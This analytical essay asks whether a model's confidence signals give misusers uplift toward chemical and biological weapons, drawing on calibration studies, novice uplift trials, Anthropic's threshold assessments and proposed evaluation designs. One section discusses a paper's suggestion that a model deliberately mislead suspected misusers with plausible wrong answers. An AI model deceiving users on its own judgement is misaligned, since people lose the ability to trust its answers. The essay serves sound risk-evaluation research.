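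This measures resolution on real laboratory outcomes, and the result is much better than in *SciPredict*, where models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether their predictions were right. Differences between the tasks may explain this. The model answered the same narrow yes-or-no question about every shell and had up to 24 hours of computing to analyse them. Its probabilities came from that analysis, whereas in *SciPredict* models rated their confidence in answers to many unrelated questions. The AUROC measures only how well the probabilities rank the shells, so the probabilities could all have been too high.

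Anthropic notes that such predictions could act as a filter that raises the hit rate in the laboratory. It calls the test a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator, because correct assembly is the simplest of many properties a virus needs. A model may therefore give a usable signal on one narrow question without showing whether the whole plan will work.

In a second test, models predicted the measured function of RNA sequences whose origin they did not know. Mythos 5.1 did better than at least 90% of the 57 skilled people whom Dyno had tested since 2018. When it received eight marked reports from an older model's attempts, it improved on every measure. That fits the argument that checked answers help a model judge new ones. The marks were supplied in this test, but in new laboratory research somebody has to do experiments to obtain them.

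### Why the errors count against CB-2 but not CB-1

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities despite its unflagged errors. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems on which experts average 0.221. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes CB-1, so it applies the label as a precaution.

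The definitions explain part of the difference, because only CB-2 requires that a team can do without a specialist's checks. The difficulty of checking answers may explain more of it. A user can compare at least some of the model's advice on a known method with the published record, but a novel design has no such record, so the user has to run an experiment or ask an expert. Anthropic describes the work behind novel weapons as "complex, open-ended, and difficult-to-verify research".

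This is the closest any of these assessments comes to saying that the cost of checking determines how much a model's errors matter. Still, poor calibration may not be the only thing keeping Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. A perfectly calibrated model that produces no new ideas could keep a team from pursuing bad designs, but it wouldn't give the team a good one.

### Two trials with novices

Two studies published in February 2026 went beyond expert ratings and compared what novices in biology achieved with and without models.

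*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gave 57 people eight sets of multiple-choice, written and coding tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with or without models.

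The ratio of right to wrong answers was 4.16 times as high for participants with models as for those without (odds ratio, 95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about three and a half times as high, rising from about 5% to a little over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 0.277. Experts who had the internet but no models scored 0.222, and novices without models scored 0.051.

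The trial recorded participants' confidence every 30 minutes. Those with models were more confident throughout, and most of their ratings were between 90 and 100. Answers given with 100% confidence scored about 0.45 on average with models and 0.35 without, so more than half of the answers that assisted novices felt certain about were wrong. Assisted novices were better calibrated, but if they felt certain at least a fifth more often than unassisted novices, they still gave more confidently wrong answers in total.

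Participants also struggled to decide which model answers to trust. About 83% of those with models tried to verify some of the output, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 0.492, while novices with models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the best model scored 0.605 and the novices scored 0.422.

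These gaps give a rough idea of how much participants lost by not knowing what to rely on. They probably overstate the loss, since nobody could have known beforehand which model would do best. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the novices did better than any model alone, so their own judgement sometimes helped.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that used harmless materials to represent stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them the goals but not the methods, and the staff who assessed the results did not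 know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table also gives each result as an odds ratio, for comparison with the in silico trial's odds ratio of 4.16.

| Task | Success with the internet only | Success with models as well | Odds ratio |
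|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately | 78% | 82% | 1.3 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.8 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.8 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.6 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Hong and colleagues later pooled the five tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a moderate decrease in the likelihood of success to a large increase.

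Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more participants reached the step with models than without. Participants with models also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference.

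Hong and colleagues recorded participants' confidence only as general predictions, made in the second and eighth weeks, of how well they would do. Over that time, participants with models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without them increasingly believed that models would have helped. Neither trial recorded or varied how confident the models were in individual answers, so neither can separate uplift caused by that confidence from other uplift.

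### Does the cost of checking explain the gap?

Participants in the in silico trial succeeded once they found the right answer, but in the laboratory that was only the first step, and a wrong answer could waste days before anyone noticed. If novices can't recognise a model's mistakes, those mistakes should set them back more where each attempt takes longer. Hong and colleagues explain models' strong benchmark results in a similar way. They suggest that experts can judge a model's output and ask good follow-up questions, while novices may not know when an answer is wrong or incomplete. Anthropic's testers described the same difference between experts and novices.

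The DNA task fits this account best. The models often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without them, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. An unflagged error could waste the time they spent assembling the DNA and having it checked. The benefit of the models was clearest for growing cells, where participants could get step-by-step instructions from them.

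However, the trial removed much of the difficulty and expense of checking that a real misuser would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, free materials and as many attempts as time allowed. The work was safe and legal, and they could get DNA sequencing results within a day. If checking had been the main obstacle, more participants should have succeeded. Those who succeeded at the three hardest tasks typically needed only two attempts, while many others never got far enough to have much to test. On the DNA task, fewer than three in ten reached even the intermediate goal, which allowed several mutations in a single product.

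It is also unclear whether a warning would have been enough. A participant who learned that a sequence was probably wrong would still have needed the right one, which the models may not have been able to provide. Low accuracy, rather than poor calibration, could explain the result on the DNA task.

The in silico trial did not make checking easy either. Participants could consult other sources, but they could not run an experiment to see whether an answer would work. They did well because the graders credited right answers whether or not participants had grounds to believe them. The two trials therefore differ at least as much in what they counted as success as in how hard it was to check an answer.

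A comparison within the in silico trial supports that point. On the longest exercise, which was the most like a real project, novices with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582. They had all received the key scientific paper beforehand, which probably left the models with less to add, and an omission from the instructions also complicates the scoring. The largest gain came on a coding exercise, where the average score was 0.778 with models and 0.167 without. Participants could presumably run their code, which would fit the verification account, but both groups scored zero on another coding exercise.

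Manual skill is another explanation, though not a complete one. Laboratory work depends on movements and visual judgements that are hard to learn from text, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But growing cells also requires considerable manual skill, and more than half of the participants without models succeeded at that task. The models helped least with assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty was in choosing the right sequences and materials.

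Both trials used models of the same generation, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, so the models' age can't explain the gap. But their age does limit what either trial can show about current models. Mythos 5.1, working alone, scores about twice as high on the Virology Capabilities Test as novices did with help from those older models, although Anthropic used an updated version of the test. A laboratory trial with current models could find a larger effect, particularly if those models make fewer errors with DNA sequences.

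The laboratory trial was also too small to reliably detect a modest benefit, with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks. It is much less likely to have missed an effect as large as the one in silico. If models had multiplied the odds by 4.16, about 23% of the participants with models (17 or 18 people) would have finished the core tasks, but only four did.

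The gap between the trials is probably real, but it has several plausible explanations. At most, the evidence supports the claim that novices had trouble recognising bad advice and lost time because of it on at least one laboratory task. The claim that a better confidence signal would have helped them finish is still an inference.

### Can undetected errors act as a safeguard?

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* argues that, if errors hold novices back, it might be safer for a model to mislead a suspected misuser than to refuse. A refusal is easy to recognise and may send a determined person elsewhere, whereas a plausible wrong answer can waste that person's effort while making them more confident. Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, so refusals were evidently a weak barrier in that trial.

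However, the trial didn't compare refusals with misleading answers, so it doesn't show which works better. The argument also depends on how easily users can check answers. A wrong answer wastes little time if the user can check it in a minute, and a user with several models may notice that their answers differ. It would cause the longest delay when testing it is slow and expensive. Even then, a person acting on wrong advice might injure others.

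The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo shows that a wealthy organisation can fail to recognise a basic error for a long time. *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Richard Danzig and colleagues, describes the group's attempts to develop biological weapons in the early 1990s, drawing partly on interviews with imprisoned members. The group had its own facilities and some members with scientific training. It released biological material several times, and as far as anyone knows these releases harmed nobody. At least one of its products was a harmless type from the start. The members seem not to have understood this when they released it, although the surviving accounts leave some doubt.

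Aum in effect tested its product by releasing it, which was a very poor test. Each release risked discovery and taught the members almost nothing, because when it had no effect they could not tell which part of their work had failed. Somebody whose judgement they trusted could have told them far more by doubting the product beforehand. Those doubts might have led them to correct the mistake or to give up on biology sooner.

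The case is from long before language models. The group also had other technical problems, so correcting this one error might not have given it a working weapon. Its undetected errors protected the people it meant to kill with biological weapons, but they didn't end its attempts at mass killing, because it was also working on chemical weapons and succeeded with those.

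## Where do chemical threats fall between the two?

Chemistry probably falls between software and biology because a model's claims about it vary so much in how hard they are to check. A user can look up some claims in a minute, while testing others could kill the person who does it. There is little direct evidence of how much a model's confidence helps with either kind of claim. That evidence consists mainly of three experts' ratings of one model and a study of how well older models judged their own answers to chemistry questions.

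### Cheap claims and dangerous ones

Chemists have recorded the properties of many known substances, so anyone can check much of what a model states about them against a reference. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChemBench, a set of 2,788 chemistry questions. Human experts in the study looked up some of the facts in specialised databases. An AI system that could search scientific papers still struggled with questions that required such facts, probably because the facts were in the databases and not in the papers.

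Some laboratory feedback is also quick. Many chemical reactions finish within hours or days, whereas Anthropic expects making a biological weapon to take months. Aum Shinrikyo succeeded with chemical weapons but not with biological ones. This fits the idea that chemical work gives clearer feedback, but a single group's record can't show that feedback made the difference.

Easy checks also change how much a model's confidence helps a user. Suppose a user has 20 answers, two of them right, and can risk only one dangerous test. Picking at random gives a 10% chance of success. A lookup that eliminates nine of the 18 wrong answers raises this to 18%. If the model has low confidence in the same nine, its confidence adds nothing, but if it has low confidence in six of the other nine, ruling those out too raises the chance to 40%. In practice, the lookup and the model's confidence may rule out many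 of the same answers, because a model's knowledge is probably strongest on the published record. Mirza and colleagues suspect that the models they tested relied on how close a molecule was to the training data instead of reasoning about its structure.

### When the test can injure the tester

Testing a toxic product can expose the tester to it. *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* quotes Kosal, who notes that handling toxic chemicals safely takes expertise even when they are well known, and is harder when nobody has studied their properties. An accident can alert doctors, neighbours and the police. Buying materials can attract attention before any test begins because, as *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* points out, long-standing rules restrict possession of certain compounds and their ingredients.

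The danger of a test, unlike its price, may depend on whether the answer is right. Testing a wrong answer can be dangerous because something unexpected happens, and testing a right one because the product is as toxic as intended. The table again assumes a user with an endless supply of answers, 20% of them right, and gives each dangerous test a 10% chance of ending the project before it succeeds.

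| Which tests are dangerous | Eventual success without a signal | Eventual success with a perfect signal | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 64% | 90% | 26 |
| Only tests of wrong answers | 71% | 100% | 29 |
| Only tests of right answers | 90% | 90% | 0 |

A perfect signal lets the user skip every wrong answer and avoid the accidents those answers would have caused. It doesn't make a working product less dangerous, because the user still has to test one right answer. Even a user who trusted the model enough to skip that test would have to make and handle the product.

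Mirza and colleagues warn that misleading answers about chemical safety could harm students and members of the public who rely on them. Better-calibrated safety advice would protect those people, but it would also directly reduce the danger of each test to a misuser.

Chemistry remains within reach despite these dangers. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments place too much weight on hands-on skill as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His success doesn't show how many others gave up or injured themselves. The case also predates chatbots, so it raises the baseline for measuring their uplift.

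### 40,000 candidates and no tests

In 2021 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, showed how easily a computer can propose toxic molecules. Their drug-design software, which is not a language model, proposed 40,000 substances in less than six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The substances included known chemical weapons, and the software predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than an established nerve agent. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, a report on the conference where the team presented this work, calls such developments a wake-up call.

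The team did not narrow down the list or test any of the molecules on it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, concludes that the demonstration showed how easily someone could redirect such software but did not show that the new molecules were toxic.

The known weapons on the list provide a partial check because published records confirm their toxicity, but they don't show what share of the new molecules would be toxic. If that share were 1%, a user who could test five would have about a 5% chance of finding a toxic one. If choosing by the software's scores raised the share to 20% among the molecules tested, the chance would be 67%. With 40,000 candidates, the user's success depends mostly on how well the scores separate toxic molecules from non-toxic ones, which nobody measured.

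Even a correct prediction of toxicity would not show that anyone could make the molecule. Kosal describes a "huge gap" between predicting a structure and actually making it, confirming it and measuring its properties. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory might not be possible in practice. Someone who would settle for a known weapon needn't choose among thousands of untested candidates, so uncertainty about which candidates are toxic matters mainly for novel weapons, the subject of CB-2.

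### What can three experts' ratings support?

Anthropic had three chemistry experts rate the uplift from Claude Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two considered its help equivalent to that of Mythos 5 and comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, which matches the scale's description of a 3. The third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. The median rating from the biology experts was 2.

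The chemistry ratings would also average about 2, which describes none of the three experts' experiences. Two of the three gave the higher rating. If the three were a random sample of chemistry experts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such experts who would give that rating would be 9% to 99%.

The experts may also have been rating different things, because each score applies to a scenario that an expert developed with the model. The score of 0 could reflect a harder scenario, less skilful prompting, or an expert who already knew all the information the model provided.

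The ratings support the claim that some experts find the model as helpful as a specialist on some chemical problems. For a safety decision, this matters more than the average rating, because a misuser needs help with only one plan. But an expert can find advice convincing and still be wrong about whether it would work. The scale also doesn't record whether the model marked its doubtful answers, so the ratings can't show how much of the uplift comes from the model indicating its confidence.

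*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but criticises Anthropic for relying on the subjective judgement of so few experts and for not disclosing any independent check. Anthropic's automated tests of weapons-related capabilities are all biological, so they don't fill the gap in chemistry. The criticism of the model's calibration draws on feedback from both biology and chemistry, so it doesn't show whether the model was more overconfident in one than in the other.

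In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also gave chemical threats lower priority than biological threats with pandemic potential. It reasoned that a chemical catastrophe would probably require many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to detect the attackers before the damage became catastrophic. This is a reason to expect less damage from each successful attack, but not a reason to expect a model's confidence to be less useful. An attacker who has to succeed many times without being caught has more reason to avoid failures.

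### How well do models judge their own chemistry answers?

The best models in ChemBench got more questions right than the best human chemist, but many were poorly calibrated. Mirza and colleagues asked several leading models to rate, from 1 to 5, their confidence that they could answer each question correctly. For some models, the ratings had no meaningful relationship with whether the answers were right.

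On questions about the safety of compounds, GPT-4 gave a confidence of 1 for the only question it got right and an average of 4 for the six it got wrong. A user who followed these ratings would have relied on the wrong answers first. But there were only seven questions, and if GPT-4 had assigned the same ratings at random, the right answer would still have had at least a one-in-seven chance of getting the lowest rating.

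Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were more informative on average, but not on every topic. On questions about hazard labels, its average confidence was 2.0 out of 5 when it was right and 1.83 when it was wrong. The study calls a model well calibrated if the share of right answers rises with its rating. This property is closer to resolution than to calibration, since a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability.

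The study also tested models on a task closer to choosing between candidates: picking which of two compounds to pursue in an early search for a drug. Chemists at a drug company had already made the same choices. The chemists agreed with one another reasonably well, but the models' choices often matched theirs no better than random guesses. Experiments can't confirm a preference, so this is only indirect evidence of how well models could rank candidates by toxicity or any other property.

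These results come from models available in 2024. No study from 2026 appears to have measured calibration on hazardous chemistry. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) is the closest. It tested models that graded written answers, including chemistry explanations, and stated their confidence in the grades. One model's calibration error on the chemistry answers was 0.197 without extended reasoning and 0.142 with it.

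With extended reasoning, the model graded 77.5% of the chemistry answers correctly. If it had stated 77.5% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.174 (0.775 × 0.225), but its actual score was slightly worse, at 0.187. By this measure, a user who relied on its stated confidence would have done slightly worse than one who knew only its average accuracy. The confidence might still have helped to rank the grades by how likely they were to be correct. Grading is very different from advising on a dangerous experiment, and Michael and colleagues found that models in general become more overconfident as tasks get harder.

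### What accuracy scores leave out

Developers often use multiple-choice questions to screen models for hazardous chemistry knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses one such test, WMDP-Chem, and cautions that higher accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model could help in practice. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) combines hazardous-knowledge benchmarks with studies of how much the model helps people. It also uses chemical images to test whether the model answers safe questions accurately and refuses dangerous ones. Neither accuracy nor refusals show whether a user could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

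Suppose two models score equally on the benchmark, each getting 61 out of 100 four-option questions right. The first always answers 48 of them correctly and picks at random on the other 52, getting a quarter of those right. The second assigns 61% confidence to every answer. If the first model's stated confidence is accurate, a user can pick out the 48 answers that are certain to be right. If testing an answer is worthwhile only above 90% confidence, the user could use all 48, but none of the second model's answers.

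Multiple-choice questions also provide a check that a real user may not have. If a model's calculation gives a result that isn't among the options, the model can try again. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) removed this help by requiring short written answers to 816 questions, mostly about the structures and reactions of organic molecules. Models that reason at length got 50 to 57% right, while the others got 3 to 7%. Random guessing would score 25% on a test with four options, so a multiple-choice version could have hidden how little the weaker models knew.

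An accuracy score also gives every question the same weight, however hard the answer is to check. On questions that Mirza and colleagues took from a German certification exam on hazardous chemicals, GPT-4 scored 71% and the human experts 3%, yet models did poorly on chemical safety overall. The exam questions came from an existing question bank, and a user could presumably look up many of the answers. A model could therefore score higher on such questions without becoming more reliable on claims that only a dangerous experiment could check.

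## How could an evaluation measure the effect?

Researchers could measure the effect with a harmless puzzle. Every participant would get the same answers from a model, but only half would see the model's confidence in each answer. Each participant could test a limited number of answers, and some would be allowed more tests than others. If the claim is right, seeing the confidence should help people with few tests much more than people with many. Measuring the effect on complete laboratory projects would take thousands of participants, and when the work is dangerous, evaluators can't find out which answers are right.

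### A two-by-two experiment

The puzzle could be a simulated greenhouse in which a plant flowers only under certain settings. A model proposes 60 combinations of settings, three of which work. The researchers collect these answers in advance, so the model's accuracy is 5% for every participant. They let half of the participants test six combinations and the other half test 30. Within each half, they show the model's confidence to randomly chosen participants.

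Suppose the ten answers with the highest confidence include two of the three right ones, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.85 would produce. The table gives the chance of finding at least one working combination, assuming people who can't see the confidence choose at random and people who can see it start with those ten.

| | Six tests | 30 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence hidden | 28% | 88% |
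| Confidence shown | 87% | 100% |
| Difference in percentage points | 59 | 12 |

The hypothesis predicts a larger difference with six tests than with 30. An equal difference in both columns, or a larger one with 30 tests, would refute it, provided the experiment had enough participants to rule out a predicted gap large enough to matter. If the confidence made no difference in either column, people would not be acting on it, so it would provide no uplift that the number of tests could change.

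The percentages are calculated, and participants may not behave in line with the calculation's assumptions. Some may recognise bad answers without help, which would raise the success rate when the confidence scores are hidden. Others may ignore the scores, or trust them so much that they submit an answer without testing it. The experiment should let participants submit untested answers or give up, since either choice would affect a real misuser's chance of success.

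A poor choice of test budgets could lead to the wrong conclusion. With a single test, the chance of success is 5% without the model's confidence and 20% with it, a difference of 15 percentage points. An experiment that compared one test with six would find a larger difference with six, which might seem to refute the hypothesis. Measured as a ratio, however, the advantage falls steadily, from fourfold with one test to about threefold with six and almost nothing with 30. Researchers should therefore use several budgets and decide beforehand whether to compare percentage points or ratios.

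A limit on the number of tests represents only part of verification cost. In other versions, each test could reduce the participant's winnings to represent lost money, impose a wait to represent lost time, or carry a 10% chance of ending the game to represent injury or arrest, although losing a game is much less frightening than any of these real consequences.

A model expresses confidence through its wording as well as its scores, so the version of an answer without confidence should contain no hedges. Both versions should also be equally long, because Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust longer explanations more. Another group could see the same scores shuffled among the answers. If real scores helped more than shuffled ones, the added benefit would come from the information in them rather than from seeing a number. The researchers would have to warn all participants that the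 scores might be uninformative.

### What existing experiments have varied

Researchers have already tried most parts of this design separately. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people answered eight medical questions with the help of answers the researchers had prepared, half of them wrong. Three groups saw the model's uncertainty in different forms and a fourth did not. None of the displays reliably improved participants' accuracy, perhaps because the questions were hard. The uncertainty scores may also have been poor, since the researchers deliberately did not select answers whose scores were good. The study did not vary the cost of checking.

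*Learning to Trust* (2026) kept an AI's accuracy at 50% and varied how its confidence differed between right and wrong decisions. Participants predicted whether each decision was right and immediately found out. Someone who can run only a few tests gets much less practice at reading a model's confidence than these participants did, so the greenhouse experiment should not give feedback on answers that participants haven't tested. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) crossed two levels of accuracy, 54% and 89%, with five levels of stated confidence, which shows that researchers can vary accuracy and stated confidence separately.

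Studies of uplift in biology have come less close to measuring the effect, because neither of the trials with novices recorded the models' confidence. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. But when a model is usually better than its user, the user can score higher by following it blindly, so the greenhouse experiment should record separately how often people rely on right answers and how often they rely on wrong ones. Only a difference between those two rates would show that people were using the model's confidence to choose which answers to rely on.

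*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) varied the safeguards around biology assistants but had no human participants. Two of six combinations of model and added filter met the study's standard for blocking risky requests without blocking too many ordinary ones. In both, the selectivity came from the model provider's own refusals, not the added filters. Similarly, if a study varies whether a model displays confidence, and the version that does also refuses more often, the researchers must separate the effect of the displayed confidence from that of the refusals.

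### What to measure

An evaluation could measure how the chance of success changes with the number of tests. In the greenhouse example, the chance rises much faster when the user has the model's confidence than when they don't, but it reaches 100% at 60 tests either way, because that is enough to try everything. Many AI evaluations use best-of-many scores, which count a problem as solved if any of a large number of attempts works. These scores measure the chance of success after many tests, when a model's confidence no longer matters.

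Another measure is accuracy as a function of the share of questions answered. The researchers rank the answers by confidence and calculate the accuracy of the top tenth, the top fifth and so on. In the greenhouse example, accuracy is 20% among the top sixth and 5% among all 60. For a model with the same answers but uninformative confidence, it would be about 5% throughout. Ordinary accuracy covers all the answers, so it would be the same for both models.

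*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) grouped an AI fact-checker's verdicts by confidence and found that the AI was more accurate than people when its confidence was high and less accurate when it was low. An overall average would have hidden this. The researchers also showed people eight selections from the AI's output to learn which parts helped them.

In its RNA design test, Anthropic used to report only the score of the best sequence that a model designed in each attempt. It now also reports the median score, which it says distinguishes recent models better. Neither score uses the model's own judgement of its designs. A simple improvement would be to also report the score of the design that the model itself ranked first. The gap between that score and the median would show how much the model's judgement adds, and the gap between it and the best score would show how much a user could still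 gain by testing.

The Brier score's components separate ranking from honesty about the odds. Suppose the model states 20% for its top ten answers and 2% for the other 50, and both figures are accurate. Its reliability error is then 0, and its resolution is

(10/60) × (0.20 − 0.05)² + (50/60) × (0.02 − 0.05)² = 0.0045

The uncertainty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the Brier score is 0.0430. A model that stated 5% for every answer would score 0.0475. The difference is only 0.0045, but for someone with six tests it raises the chance of success from 28% to 87%. An evaluator should therefore report resolution beside the success curve, and calculate both for competing answers to the same problem.

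The researchers could also change the reliability without changing the resolution, for instance by displaying 90% instead of 20% for the top ten answers. The ranking would stay the same, so any change in behaviour would be due to overconfidence. Some participants would probably submit an answer without testing it, and the experiment would measure how many.

### How many people would it take?

An experiment could instead use the outcome that matters most, which is whether people complete a whole project. Success is then so rare that the experiment becomes impractically large. For a comparison of two success rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

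7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Telling a 5% success rate from a 10% one takes 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group and 860 in total. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the largest of its kind, had 153 participants.

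The hypothesis is that the effect of confidence differs between budgets, which is called an interaction. Measuring it means subtracting one difference from another, and each difference has its own random error. If success rates are similar at both budgets, every group needs twice as many people, and there are four groups instead of two. Detecting an interaction of 5 percentage points would therefore take about 3,450 people, four times the total for a simple comparison and more than 22 times the size of Hong and colleagues' trial. If about half the people with a large budget succeeded, the random error would be greater and the total would rise to about 8,000.

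*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a false-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of 5% for new causal claims. That would increase the 3,450 to about 5,900.

The success rates on which these calculations depend are also hard to predict. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of participants without models and 40.4% of those with them to complete the core tasks, in which case about 75 people per group would have been enough. The actual rates were 6.6% without models and 5.2% with them.

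The greenhouse experiment needs far fewer people because its predicted effect is large. If everyone behaved exactly as the table assumes, about 60 participants would be enough to detect the 47-point interaction. Real participants will depart from those assumptions, but detecting even a 15-point interaction would require at most about 1,400 people if each solved one puzzle, and fewer if each solved several.

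In a laboratory trial, researchers can learn more from each participant by measuring progress through individual steps. Hong and colleagues analysed how far participants got in each task and estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. The trial's official intermediate goals were less useful because they came late in each task and did not distinguish people who made good early progress from those who made almost none.

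Hong and colleagues also counted attempts, and found that people with models needed fewer of them to succeed in growing cells. This is close to what the hypothesis predicts, since a good confidence signal should reduce failed attempts. To test the hypothesis itself, the researchers would need to record the model's confidence in each piece of advice, whether the participant tested it, and what happened. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers must watch participants directly, for safety as well as for data. Watching them could also show why somebody abandoned a piece of advice, which a log might not.

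Progress through steps is still only a proxy for completing a project. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial apparently helped with several steps, and a confidence signal could do the same without making anyone more likely to complete a project.

Participants can also break the conditions of a trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that people in a comparison group may use chatbots after hours. Participants who couldn't see the model's confidence might ask another chatbot to rate its answers, which would shrink the measured effect. An invented greenhouse reduces this risk because no outside model would know its rules. Under the standard, evaluators should also state what an experiment does and does not have the power to show. Here, they should do this for the interaction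 as well as for the overall effect of confidence.

### The evaluator cannot test dangerous answers

Evaluators can measure a model's calibration only if they know which of its answers are right. Nobody can lawfully or safely make a new weapon to see whether a model's design works, so evaluators have the same problem as a misuser who cannot test it. They have to rely on substitutes for a test, which may be wrong.

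Anthropic, for example, plans to retire an automated biology test that measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. It says it is increasingly concerned that the results "are not meaningful proxies" for whether the designs would be biologically viable. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten targets, but given that concern, it is unclear what the result means in practice.

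An unreliable grader can also make a good confidence signal look much weaker than it is. Suppose that 10% of a model's designs would work, and that a grader passes 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It then passes 26% of all the designs, and more than two-thirds of those would fail. If the model's confidence has a true AUROC of 0.85, and the grader's mistakes are unrelated to that confidence, the measured AUROC will be only about 0.60. If the grader is a similar model that makes the same mistakes, the signal can instead look better than it is.

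Automated graders therefore need testing before anyone relies on them. Mahato tried to use language models to judge how much risky content remained in an assistant's answers after the safeguards had acted. None of the judges passed the study's preset tests, so Mahato does not claim that the safeguards removed risky content or reduced biological risk. A follow-up used edited answers in which the direction of each change was known. The judges did better when they graded one criterion at a time and used a few ordered grades instead of a continuous scale. Edited answers can be used to check a grader without making anything dangerous, but they show only that the grader detects the edits, not that its scores track real danger.

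Evaluators can also use harmless tasks with known results, like Dyno Therapeutics' test on altered virus shells. The model could submit its predictions only once, so it could not learn from a failed attempt. Anthropic reported the AUROC, but evaluators could also use the model's 1,000 probabilities to calculate the Brier components and the accuracy at each level of confidence, without new laboratory work. However, a model might judge its answers less well in an area where researchers have published little.

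### How much can expert judgement support?

For most questions about dangerous work, the remaining option is to ask experts. The outside review of September 2026 accepted Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 but criticised its reliance on a few experts, and suggested that fewer than ten might have taken part in the main human evaluations. The reviewers also noted that Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since at least late May. They added that Anthropic had given outside evaluators a similar version of the model to check for some other risks, but had disclosed no such check for chemical and biological risks.

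The reviewers also had doubts about the RNA design task, one of the automated tests. People could work on it for two to three hours, while the model could use tools for at most two hours and process only a limited amount of text. They estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources. If more resources would have raised the model's score, the test understates what a determined user could get from the model.

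Expert judgement is still useful. Experts noticed that the model misreported papers and presented guesses as firm estimates, problems that Anthropic's automated tests were not designed to find. A small group can also be enough to show that a weakness exists. If each expert independently has a 30% chance of noticing it, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten experts will.

A small group of experts is much less able to show that a model lacks an ability. Anthropic reports that no expert it has consulted has yet rated a model's help as equal to a world-leading specialist's. If ten randomly chosen experts all failed to get such help, the share of experts who could get it might still be as high as 26% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Anthropic's decision also rests on weaknesses that experts saw in the model's help. Whether those weaknesses would stop a well-resourced team depends on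 how often they occur and how easily the team could work around them. A handful of experts can't estimate either precisely.

Evaluators can use expert judgement on a larger scale. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. At least two technical and two operational experts rated each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. When their ratings differed too much, another expert joined them.

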